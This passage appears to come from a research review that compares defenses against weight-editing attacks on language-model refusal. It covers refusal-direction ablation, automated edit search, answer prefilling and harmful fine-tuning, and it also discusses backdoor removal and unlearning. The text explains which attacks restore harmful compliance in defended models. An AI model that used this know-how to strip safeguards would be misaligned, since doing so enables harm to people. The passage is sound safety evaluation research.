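Most results so far come from each method's own developers, who chose the models, the edits and the judges. If one paper reports an attack success rate of 10% and another 50%, the difference may come from the edit rather than the defense. In the broadest comparison available, Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defenses with the same edits, prompts and judges. Coalson and Hong's smaller comparison includes DeepRefusal and fail-closed training, which Brugere and colleagues did not test.

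### The benchmark and its composite score

The seven defenses are INSEP, ReFAT, LAT, ART, AMRA, circuit breakers and Booster, which aims to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues used each one to train eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with three random seeds per model. AMRA has results for only seven models because it does not fit Phi-4's architecture.

They then attacked every trained model in five ways. Four edit the weights: one ablates the difference in means, one does the same but adds an offset, one removes several directions, and one is an automated search that varies the edit. The fifth leaves the weights unchanged and writes the opening words of the model's answer.

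A classifier scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. The average is the harm score, which is similar to an attack success rate but gives partial credit. A second model judges whether answers are coherent, whether they address the question directly, and whether the model refuses harmless requests. The composite score combines these measures with the MMLU knowledge test:

composite = (1 − average harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

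For LAT on Qwen2.5-7B, the five harm scores are 0.109, 0.608, 0.192, 0.862 and 0.002. They average 0.355, and subtracting that from 1 gives the first factor, 0.645. Coherence is 0.865, directness is 0.833 and the share of harmless requests not refused is 0.919. The middle factor is 0.833, the lowest of these three. MMLU fell from 0.782 to 0.775, a ratio of 0.991. The composite is 0.645 × 0.833 × 0.991, or about 0.53.

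A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, so Brugere and colleagues also compute a worst-case composite from the highest harm score instead of the average. For LAT on this model, the first factor falls from 0.645 to 0.138 and the composite from 0.53 to 0.11. Much of LAT's ordinary composite score therefore comes from withstanding weaker attacks that an attacker would not need to use.

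### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

The table gives harm scores under three of the edits. The quality column shows the lowest of the three quality measures.

| Defense | Harm, one direction removed | Harm, several directions removed | Harm, automated search | Quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 0.470 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.797 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.459 |
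| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.961 | 0.292 |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.533 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.949 | 0.552 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.942 | 0.607 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.936 | 0.865 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.527 | 0.419 |

LAT lowered the harm from ablating one direction by about a quarter, but the edit found by automated search caused as much harm in the LAT model as in the original. ReFAT barely helped against either edit.

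ART cut the harm from one-direction ablation by four-fifths, but the search raised the harm score to 0.598. Much of ART's protection on this model therefore came from making the standard edit fail, while other edits of the same general kind still worked. The search took only 4 to 21 times as long as plain ablation in Brugere and colleagues' runs. INSEP resisted the search far better, although its harm score still rose to more than three times its level under plain ablation.

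### Low harm scores from damaged models

AMRA has the lowest harm scores in the table, but only about half of its answers were coherent and direct. A model that can't write a usable answer will score as harmless under any edit.

The most extreme case is LAT on Llama-3.2-1B. Ablation produced a harm score of only 0.003, which by itself would rank this model as the best defended in the benchmark. But the model refused 86% of harmless requests before the edit and all of them after it. Its MMLU score had also dropped from 0.467 to 0.309 before the edit, and its composite score was 0.087.

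LAT's settings may partly explain the result. Brugere and colleagues list its default as perturbing the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, the layers that Sheshadri and colleagues chose for 32-layer models. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. The result shows how misleading a harm score can be, but it is weak evidence about how well LAT would work on a small model with settings chosen for that model.

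ART did less obvious damage. Llama-3.2-1B trained with ART often answered harmful requests with a vague offer to help or a claim not to understand. Brugere and colleagues compared a keyword detector with their judge on 500 harmful prompts and found 163 such replies among the cases where the two disagreed. They suspected that a follow-up might draw out the harmful answer, so they asked the model to continue or repeated the request. None of the 163 second replies was harmful, and 159 repeated the same non-answer word for word. The evasion prevented harmful answers in this test, but only about 67% of the model's answers were direct. ART's training objective rewards any change that makes the edited model worse at predicting harmful text, so it is not surprising that some models learned to give evasive replies.

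The judge makes mistakes too. It marked 37 of INSEP's answers to the same 500 prompts as refusals although they gave harmful help, often after a warning. These errors do not affect the harm scores, which come from the separate classifier, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences in over-refusal.

### Why the benchmark does not measure edit rank

Removing several directions from the undefended Qwen model gave a harm score of 0.197, compared with 0.801 for removing one. If removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, an editor can remove it along with others that hardly matter, so the best edit of several directions should do at least as much harm as the best edit of one. The benchmark's edit of several directions must therefore have chosen them badly for this model or damaged the answers. A defended model's low score under this edit is almost no evidence of how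 many directions a good edit would need to remove.

The order was reversed in five of the eight undefended models, most clearly in Phi-4, where removing one direction gave 0.097 and removing several gave 0.430. Refusal in Phi-4 may depend on more than one direction, but it is equally possible that the one-direction edit used a poor estimate of the direction. The same edit scored only 0.121 on the undefended Gemma 2 2B, whereas Coalson and Hong restored compliance on 91% of requests to that model by ablating a single difference in means. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain this gap. If the standard edit already fails on a model without a defense, a low score on the defended version does not show that the defense works.

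The automated search had an average harm score of 0.820 on the undefended models and was the strongest attack on every one of them, so it is the best test in the benchmark. But it can miss edits that work. In a later experiment with tuned settings, one version of Qwen2.5-7B with circuit breakers had a harm score of 0.011 under the search and 0.824 under plain ablation, the simplest edit. An evaluator who ran only the search would have thought this model was almost immune.

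### Results across eight models

| Defense | Average harm, one direction | Average harm, search | Average composite | Range over models | Average worst-case composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.799 | 0.629–0.865 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.326–0.766 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.556 | 0.370–0.667 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.506 | 0.517 | 0.087–0.710 | 0.215 |
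| Booster | 0.353 | 0.645 | 0.474 | 0.039–0.699 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.455 | 0.820 | 0.469 | 0.251–0.660 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.704 | 0.391 | 0.292–0.512 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.378 | 0.083–0.567 | 0.326 |

INSEP has the highest average composite on all eight models and the highest worst-case composite on seven. Every other defense scored below the undefended model at least twice. Scores often vary more between models than between methods. LAT, for example, was second best on OLMo-2-13B and worst on Llama-3.2-1B. Results on one or two models, which are all that many papers on these defenses report, therefore do not reliably predict how a method will do on another model.

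ART's results suggest that training settings also matter a great deal. Brugere and colleagues found that ART's published learning rate was too low for the small adapter they trained, so they chose a higher one for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. On these two models, ART reduced the average harm after one-direction ablation from 0.63 to 0.09. On the other six, where they kept the published rate, harm rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The models differ in other ways, but ART may well have been undertrained on most of the benchmark.

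A broader test of settings covered 100 configurations for each of five defenses on Qwen2.5-7B. The best circuit-breaker model reached a composite of 0.763 (up from 0.459), the best AMRA model 0.743 (up from 0.416) and the best ART model 0.730 (up from 0.607). All three remained below the 0.864 that INSEP scored with its default settings. The search excluded LAT because of training problems, so LAT's scores come only from its default settings.

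The benchmark favors INSEP in some ways. INSEP's training includes examples whose answers already begin with compliant words, which helps against the fifth attack, and most of the other methods have nothing equivalent. This makes little difference, since without that attack INSEP's average composite is 0.789 and the next best, ART's, is 0.540. A more serious advantage is that the weight edits rely on prompts much like INSEP's own and never use a gradient search.

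### A second comparison with two kinds of direction

For each trained model, Coalson and Hong ablated a difference-in-means direction recomputed for that model and, separately, a direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search. The table gives the higher of the two attack success rates, since an attacker can try both.

| Model | No defense | Refusal training with harmful openings | Embedding perturbations | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
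|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.0% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 51.5% | 37.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 56.5% | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 42.5% | 25.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 0.0% |

Fail-closed training does best on average. It clearly outperformed DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, which is the first evidence that ten rounds of removal protect against a new direction better than one. Fail-closed training had an advantage because it used the same gradient search during training, but it also did better on Llama-3-8B under the difference in means, with 0.0% compared with 16.0% for DeepRefusal.

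DeepRefusal did much worse here than in Xie and colleagues' own tests, where no single direction restored compliance on more than 1.3% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Results for LAT on the same model vary even more, with ablation succeeding 45.0% of the time in Yu and colleagues' test, 51.5% in this one, and 87.5% to 91.0% in Xie and colleagues'. At least the first two groups seem to have attacked the same released model, and differences in prompts, judges and the form of the edit could easily account for the remaining variation. Success rates from different papers are therefore too imprecise to rank methods that score within 20 or 30 points of each other.

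Refusal training with harmful openings is ordinary fine-tuning on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. It involves no edits to the activations, yet on three of the four models it did about as well as the specialized methods or better. Over-refusal probably explains much of this. After this training, those three models answered only 26% to 40% of harmless requests that sound harmful. Gemma 2 9B still answered all of them, and ablation succeeded on it 42.5% of the time.

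The same caution applies to LAT on Llama-2-7B, which withstood 93% of the attacks but answered only 10% of the harmless prompts. The targeted adversary may have produced a more robust refusal mechanism than the untargeted one that Abbas and colleagues tested on this model, or it may have taught the model to refuse by default. LAT's result on Gemma 2 9B is stronger, because the model still answered 74% of the harmless prompts and neither direction worked on more than one request in 200. Nobody has explained why LAT protects this model but not the smaller Gemma 2 model.

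Perturbing the embeddings protected three of the four models better than LAT did. Abbas and colleagues' comparison had a similar result. Over-refusal may account for some of the difference on Llama-3-8B, where the embedding-trained model answered only 18% of the harmless prompts and the LAT model 60%. It can't explain the result on Llama-2-7B, where the embedding-trained model answered 20% and the LAT model 10%. On Gemma 2 2B, the two methods led to fairly similar over-refusal (36% and 24%), but ablation succeeded 1.0% of the time after embedding perturbations and 56.5% of the time after LAT.

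### ReFAT's published results and later attempts

Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT cut attack success under ablation from 53–93% to 10–21% in three models. In Brugere and colleagues' benchmark, ReFAT raised the harm from one-direction ablation in five of eight models, and the average rose from 0.455 to 0.643. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they "could not reliably reproduce its reported results". Muhamed and colleagues, however, list it among the trained defenses that preserve refusal under standard ablation.

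ReFAT's default settings explain little of the gap. Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B, including different removal probabilities and ranges of layers, but ReFAT's composite score improved only from 0.291 to 0.398, which is still below the undefended model's score.

The choice of models does not explain much of the difference either. None of the eight models exactly matches one that Yu and colleagues used, but the two groups used consecutive versions of Mistral-7B. On the newer version, ablation harm fell only from 0.720 to 0.588, a much smaller drop than the published one.

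Differences between the judges also can't explain why a defended model looked worse than the original. Yu and colleagues averaged three classifiers, one of which was the kind that scored harm in the benchmark. A stricter or more lenient judge might shift all the scores, but it would not change which model looked worse.

The edit probably matters more. Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT with an edit that worked on only about half of the requests to the undefended Llama-3-8B. A stronger edit might have defeated their models too.

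However, a stronger edit would not explain why ReFAT did badly when nobody edited the model. When the attacker only wrote the opening words of the answer, harm on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.101 without a defense to 0.528 with ReFAT. The ReFAT model also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original. Both changes suggest that the fine-tuning made the model more compliant in general, apart from any effect on refusal directions.

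The training data are a likely cause. Lacking the original code, Brugere and colleagues wrote their own version and trained on the standard datasets BeaverTails, for harmful prompts, and Alpaca, for harmless ones. Yu and colleagues used harmful requests written to provoke bad behavior, longer conversations, and 150 harmless requests that sound risky. The search over configurations did not vary the data. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's data without removing the direction would show whether the data alone weakened the model, but the benchmark did not include this control.

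INSEP's developers ran the benchmark that it won, and they had more reason to tune INSEP carefully than to find out why a rival's method was failing. Any resulting bias need not involve bad faith, and they gave each of the five methods in their settings search the same number of trials. Coalson and Hong also have a competing method, but their failure to reproduce ReFAT is independent of the benchmark, and they omitted ReFAT instead of reporting a poor score for it.

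The most plausible reading is that ReFAT can work with the right data and implementation, but the published test made it look stronger than it is, and the paper doesn't describe the method in enough detail for others to reproduce the result. DeepRefusal, which uses the same basic idea and has public code, held up reasonably well when another group tested it. The evidence for training with the refusal direction removed is therefore stronger than the evidence for ReFAT itself.

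### Norm, rank and search cost by method

Nobody has measured the smallest norm of an optimized edit that restores harmful behavior before and after any of these defenses. LAT is the method most directly designed to raise that norm, but after more than two years of work on LAT for language models, there is no curve showing that it does. All the tests above remove directions completely, however much of the activation lies along them, so a model could require a much larger edit after training and still fail every test.

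The evidence on rank and search effort is better, but mostly indirect. In the table, "one direction" means the most effective single direction reported against the finished model.

| Method | Best result with one direction | Edit rank | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | Over half of requests in several models, 0.5% in Gemma 2 9B | Still one in those several models | No higher in Qwen2.5-7B, lower harm under search in some others |
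| ReFAT | 10% to 21% in the original tests, far more in the benchmark | Disputed | Little or no higher in the benchmark |
| DeepRefusal | 37.5% in Llama-3-8B | Possibly above one for higher targets | Higher, since averages alone work less well |
| ART | 0.16 harm in Qwen2.5-7B, up to 0.83 in others | Unknown | Somewhat higher where training was adequate |
| Fail-closed | 17% in Llama-3-8B, at most 1.5% in three others | Probably above one | Higher |
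| Extended refusals | About 9%, from averages only | Unknown | Higher for edits based on averages |
| INSEP | 0.08 harm on average, from averages only | Unknown | Higher for edits based on averages |
| Decoys (DDO) | 8% or less on average in six model families, from averages only | Presumably still one | A few minutes of extra computation |

The table omits AMRA because its low harm scores came mostly from models that no longer answered properly. It also omits varied refusal openings because the only test of them used harmless chemistry questions.

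Fail-closed training has the strongest evidence of having raised the edit rank. Two different searches failed to find a single direction that worked on more than about one request in six, and the models still answered most harmless requests. But nobody has removed two or more new directions together from a fail-closed or DeepRefusal model, so the rank could be two or much higher. It could also still be one, if both searches missed a direction that works.

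The closest test to that is the attack by Muhamed and colleagues that removes one more newly estimated direction each round. They also tried it on Llama-3-8B with several trained defenses, including circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT. The best of these still complied with 58% of harmful requests at its worst point, not much less than the 65% for the decoys, so removing a few directions was enough to undo most of the protection. Part of the apparent small increase in rank may reflect the difficulty of finding the right directions, because each round also gives the attacker a better estimate.

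Few papers plot how success rises with the number of edits an attacker tries, though this is easy to measure. Kuo and colleagues did so for TAR and SEAM, two defenses against harmful fine-tuning. SEAM makes such fine-tuning damage the model. They prepared 96 candidate edits and counted a request as a success if any of the edits tried so far had worked. On one set of harmful prompts, a single random edit succeeded against SEAM 4% of the time, 20 edits succeeded 39% of the time, and all 96 succeeded 73% of the time. When they used separate prompts to choose the best single edit, it succeeded 58% of the time. Against TAR, the best single edit succeeded 6% of the time and all 96 together 26%.

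Someone who tried one random edit on the SEAM model would think it well protected, even though a little time spent choosing the edit would show that it is almost unprotected. Making the same kind of plot for LAT, DeepRefusal, fail-closed training and INSEP, with gradient searches and combinations of directions among the candidates, would resolve many of the table entries now marked "unknown".

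## Whether the harmful behavior is removed or more deeply suppressed

The tests so far measure how hard it is to make a defended model comply again. They cannot show whether training has removed the harmful behavior, because a behavior that is very hard to reactivate may still be there. If training has removed it, no edit that leaves the model usable should restore it, and the model should relearn it through further training no faster than a comparable model that never had it.

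The speed at which a defended model relearns a behavior means little unless it is compared with the speed at which a similar model that never had the behavior learns it. Suppose the defended model regains the behavior after 50 steps of fine-tuning. If the other model needs 5,000 steps, the defended model must have kept most of what it needed for the behavior. If the other model also needs only 50, the behavior is easy to learn, and the quick recovery is no evidence of suppression.

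### Compliance, knowledge and backdoors

A developer might want to remove a model's disposition to comply, meaning its tendency to help with harmful requests, or the knowledge that makes its harmful answers useful. Some models also contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone planted through the training data to make the model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears.

Refusal training mainly changes a model's disposition to answer harmful questions. To refuse a question about making a poison, a model has to recognize the question, but it does not have to lose any knowledge of chemistry. LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training all reward the model for refusing under some edit, and none of them penalizes it for retaining the knowledge needed to answer. Restoring the harmful behavior can therefore take a larger edit even when that knowledge is intact. In the toy model with a threshold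 of 3, raising the refusal signal from 6 to 60 would make the required edit 19 times as large, but the restored answer could be exactly the same.

The tendency to follow harmful instructions may be impossible to remove from a useful model. Following a harmful instruction takes much the same abilities as following a harmless one, and safety training adds an exception to the model's general tendency to help. Anything that disables this exception makes the model follow harmful instructions again.

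### Fine-tuning the defended models

Fine-tuning is a good test of removal because it does not depend on finding a refusal direction and can use anything the model still contains. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps, with and without each of the seven defenses in their benchmark.

| Defense | Harm after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.705 |
| AMRA | 0.716 |
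| INSEP | 0.717 |
| None | 0.727 |
| Booster | 0.759 |
| ART | 0.762 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 |
| LAT | 0.790 |

The defenses made almost no difference, although the same models had differed greatly under weight edits. Even Booster, which is designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, scored slightly higher than the undefended model. LAT scored highest. This damaged model had refused most harmless requests before any attack, but a short period of training made it comply with most harmful ones.

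The defended models did not lag behind the undefended one. This favors suppression, because a model should have lagged if its defense had removed something that harmful answers depend on. The small differences between defenses mean little, since each score is an average over only three seeds.

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark because it did not distinguish between the defenses. That is a sensible reason when the aim is to rank them, but these similar results are the main finding on whether the defenses remove the harmful behavior.

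The test has no control model that never had the behavior, so it cannot show whether 100 steps is fast or slow. It also measures each model only once, at 100 steps, so a defended model that started complying with harmful requests after 20 steps would look the same as one that started after 90. The harm score reflects whether an answer is compliant, specific and convincing, but a small model can write a convincing answer that is wrong, so the experiment measures the tendency to comply more than knowledge.

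Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for released models in a larger study, *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, and searched for the most effective settings in each case. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The worst-case harm score exceeded 0.74 for every model.

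Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one trained with LAT and one with ReFAT. Only two of the five showed a partial improvement, and neither was the LAT or ReFAT model. TAR lowered the worst-case harm by 0.12, but the model trained with it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

The study also includes base models, which have not had instruction or safety training and so are close to a control for the disposition. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without an added defense, both base and safety-trained models reached average harm scores of 0.82 to 0.85 under malicious tampering. Fine-tuning therefore brings a model to about the same level of harm whether or not it has had safety training, though the comparison does not show which kind of model gets there faster.

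Some defenses did help against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. With the full attack, every defended model they tuned in this way scored at least 0.82. This pattern is consistent with deeper suppression, in which the harmful behavior is harder to restore but still present.

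Harmful behavior can return abruptly during retraining. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a method for training models out of deception. After retraining on ten examples of the old behavior, the model was deceptive on only 2% to 3% of held-out questions, but after 25 examples the rate was 88.3%. An evaluator who stopped retraining at ten examples might have concluded that the method had removed the deception.

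### Removing backdoors with latent adversarial training

The best case that LAT removes harmful behavior rather than suppressing it comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested it on backdoors and unlearning as well as jailbreaks. A backdoor is a promising target for removal because it is narrow and was added to a model that worked without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that another group had backdoored. Each model behaved normally unless its trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, in which case it gave helpful answers to harmful requests. The defender did not know the trigger and had only a separate collection of harmful text as a guide to the bad behavior. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, with DPO under LAT's perturbations. A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer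 answers. The table covers four of the backdoors.

| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

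DPO alone left four of the five backdoors working to some degree and strengthened the fifth. Adding LAT made the answers far safer and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point relative to DPO alone. The optimizer can apparently find perturbations that act much like the trigger, so the model learns to resist the trigger without ever seeing it. This result is much stronger than anything LAT has achieved against directional ablation.

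The training does not quite remove the backdoors. A trigger phrase should have little effect on a model with no backdoor, but in these models the triggers still lowered the safety score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, with the largest drop from ILoveAppleJuice. The backdoor may not explain all of this drop, because an odd string in a prompt could lower any model's score. Putting the same phrases into a clean model would show how much of the drop is a remnant of the backdoor. Another useful test would be to teach the backdoor again to a treated model and to a clean one, and compare how many examples each needs. Sheshadri and colleagues measured only the safety scores and MMLU.

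### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning methods aim to make a model lose particular knowledge, so they are a more direct test of removal than refusal training is. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. Their baseline trained the model away from the original text and toward a version rewritten without the books' distinctive details. They then measured how familiar the model still seemed with the books, including when they asked in Spanish or included a plot summary in the prompt.

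The original model's familiarity score was 0.683 when prompted in Spanish and 0.575 when the prompt included a summary. The baseline lowered these scores to 0.038 and 0.116, and adding LAT lowered them to 0.012 and 0.039. MMLU fell from 46.7% to 45.6% with the baseline and to 43.9% with LAT. These tests vary only the prompt, so they would give much the same result for thorough suppression as for removal.

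In a second experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the chat model Zephyr-7B to unlearn potentially dangerous material on biology and computer security. They used two methods. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely, and RMU pushes the activations on such text toward a random vector. They tested the models with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing scores 25%. To test relearning, they then retrained each model on two examples of the unwanted text, repeated up to 20 times.

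On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning, but the individual scores complicate that conclusion. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Method and topic | Original score | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
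|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent and LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, security | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU and LAT, security | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

After relearning, the models trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) scored lower than the others, but they had also started lower and regained at least as many points. They closed a smaller percentage of the gap partly because their gap was larger, so the percentages overstate how much LAT slows relearning.

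Two short examples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of what the gradient-ascent models regained in biology must already have been in their weights. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that LAT removes the mechanisms behind harmful behavior. Taken alone, the relearning results suggest suppression rather than removal.

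Later tests are less favorable to LAT. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU with LAT. They then tried 11 attacks on each model, five that used only prompts and six that changed the model's activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for some of the methods.

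| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU and LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM, which trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering closed 70% of the gap for RMU and 84% for RMU with LAT, so the advantage that Sheshadri and colleagues found for LAT did not appear here. This suggests that any benefit from LAT is small or depends on the setup. It is not good evidence that LAT makes relearning easier, because the version with LAT had unlearned less before tampering and the two research groups used different models and attacks. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model could barely write fluent answers.

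The study's strongest evidence for suppression is the speed of recovery. A single step of fine-tuning on harmless biology text raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. That text did not contain the missing material, so fine-tuning must have restored access to knowledge that the unlearning had left in place.

Che and colleagues ran parallel tests on nine released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, including Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model. Tampering succeeded against all eight, and fine-tuning runs of at most 16 steps were among the most effective attacks.

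They also compared which attacks worked on which unlearned models. The main difference was between fine-tuning on the unwanted text and all the other attacks, including those that perturb activations. A model's resistance to activation edits therefore does not reliably predict how quickly it will relearn, as the INSEP results also suggest.

### Models that never learned the material

The missing control is expensive because it requires training a second model from scratch on data without the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on all the data. For others, filters removed documents that mentioned the sensitive topics, and the strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The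 filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models defended after training, which included the unfiltered model with circuit breakers, with and without LAT.

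The contrast was even clearer when the models were fine-tuned on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores did not change, while the protection from circuit breakers quickly disappeared. Unrelated text can restore only knowledge that a model has already learned and suppressed.

The filtered models are an imperfect control because the filter also removed some harmless biology. That removal alone could make the sensitive material slower to learn, whether or not the model had seen it before. This is unlikely to explain a difference of more than tenfold, and it could not explain the results with encyclopedia text.

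Part of an apparent recovery can also come from the test format. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Optimized perturbations of the activations raised even the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The perturbations had probably activated an ability to guess rather than hidden knowledge. A recovered score in the 40s is therefore weak evidence that knowledge survived, though the scores of 55% to 71% in the tests above are too high for guessing alone to explain.

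Another reason not to require zero knowledge after removal is that a model can infer some of the removed facts from other data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model trained on about six million Wikipedia articles, in which each article has its own small set of neurons alongside neurons that all articles share. Turning off an article's neurons is meant to remove what the model learned only from that article. The paper compares the result with a model retrained without the article. Some facts disappeared in both, but both could still work out others from related articles. Successful removal should leave a model that knows as much as the retrained one, which may still be a good deal.

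When Ghosal and colleagues used this design to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the removal also resisted a relearning attack that reversed ordinary gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps. Removal after training is evidently possible in some models. But this removal worked because the design had kept the knowledge separate from the start, and none of the refusal defenses uses a model built this way.

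Filtering does not provide the same control for the disposition to comply. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers to questions about biological threats. The filtered models lacked this knowledge but were still willing to use it when the passages supplied it, and they answered well. The models with circuit breakers mostly did not. No model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage.

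O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which a model can develop without specific facts.

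### A scale of cost or a difference in kind

One view is that removal and suppression differ only in degree, because any model can learn anything with enough data and computation, even if it has never encountered the subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of what their models saw in training, are not a large amount in absolute terms. For a developer about to publish a model's weights, the practical question is how hard it would be for someone to restore the behavior. If it were hard enough, it would not matter whether the model still had the behavior.

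The strongest support for this view comes from Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026). They trained models of up to about one billion parameters on filtered data and, at regular intervals, added a training step that made the models assign lower probability to medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each finished model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

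| Largest model | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

A model whose medical knowledge was suppressed during training needed about 20 times as much further training to acquire that knowledge as a model trained without most of the medical text. Removing knowledge should make relearning it no slower than learning it for the first time, so slow relearning can come from an obstacle that training has put in the way. A model that relearns more slowly than the control therefore doesn't necessarily lack more knowledge than the control does.

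The amount of training needed to undo filtering also depends heavily on what counts as undoing it. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, 0.10 million tokens were enough to undo filtering alone, while in O'Brien and colleagues' tests it withstood 300 million. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and measured when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well it could answer specialist questions. Some medical text also remained after Glarou and Jaggi's filtering, so their filtered model could still learn some medicine from it.

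The opposing view is that removal differs in kind from suppression because an editor has to supply removed knowledge, whereas suppressed knowledge is still in the weights and the editor only has to make it accessible again. Two models might both take two million tokens to retrain, one because the knowledge is hard to reach and the other because it is missing. A better attack could reduce the retraining needed for the first model to almost nothing, but any attack on the second would still have to provide the missing facts.

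Earlier defenses give some reason to take this distinction seriously. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defenses withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. Suppressed behavior tends to become easier to restore as people look for better methods. Glarou and Jaggi tried several learning rates and schedules against each model, but a different kind of attack might still reduce their factor of 20.

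Another way to test this distinction is to retrain a model on some of the facts it is supposed to have forgotten, then ask about the rest. A model that has lost the facts should recover only those it is taught again or can infer from them. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports this test for five common unlearning methods. In the most severe case, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material raised accuracy on the remainder above 60%. Retraining on harmless instructions also brought back knowledge in most of the models. The models had therefore kept facts that the retraining did not supply.

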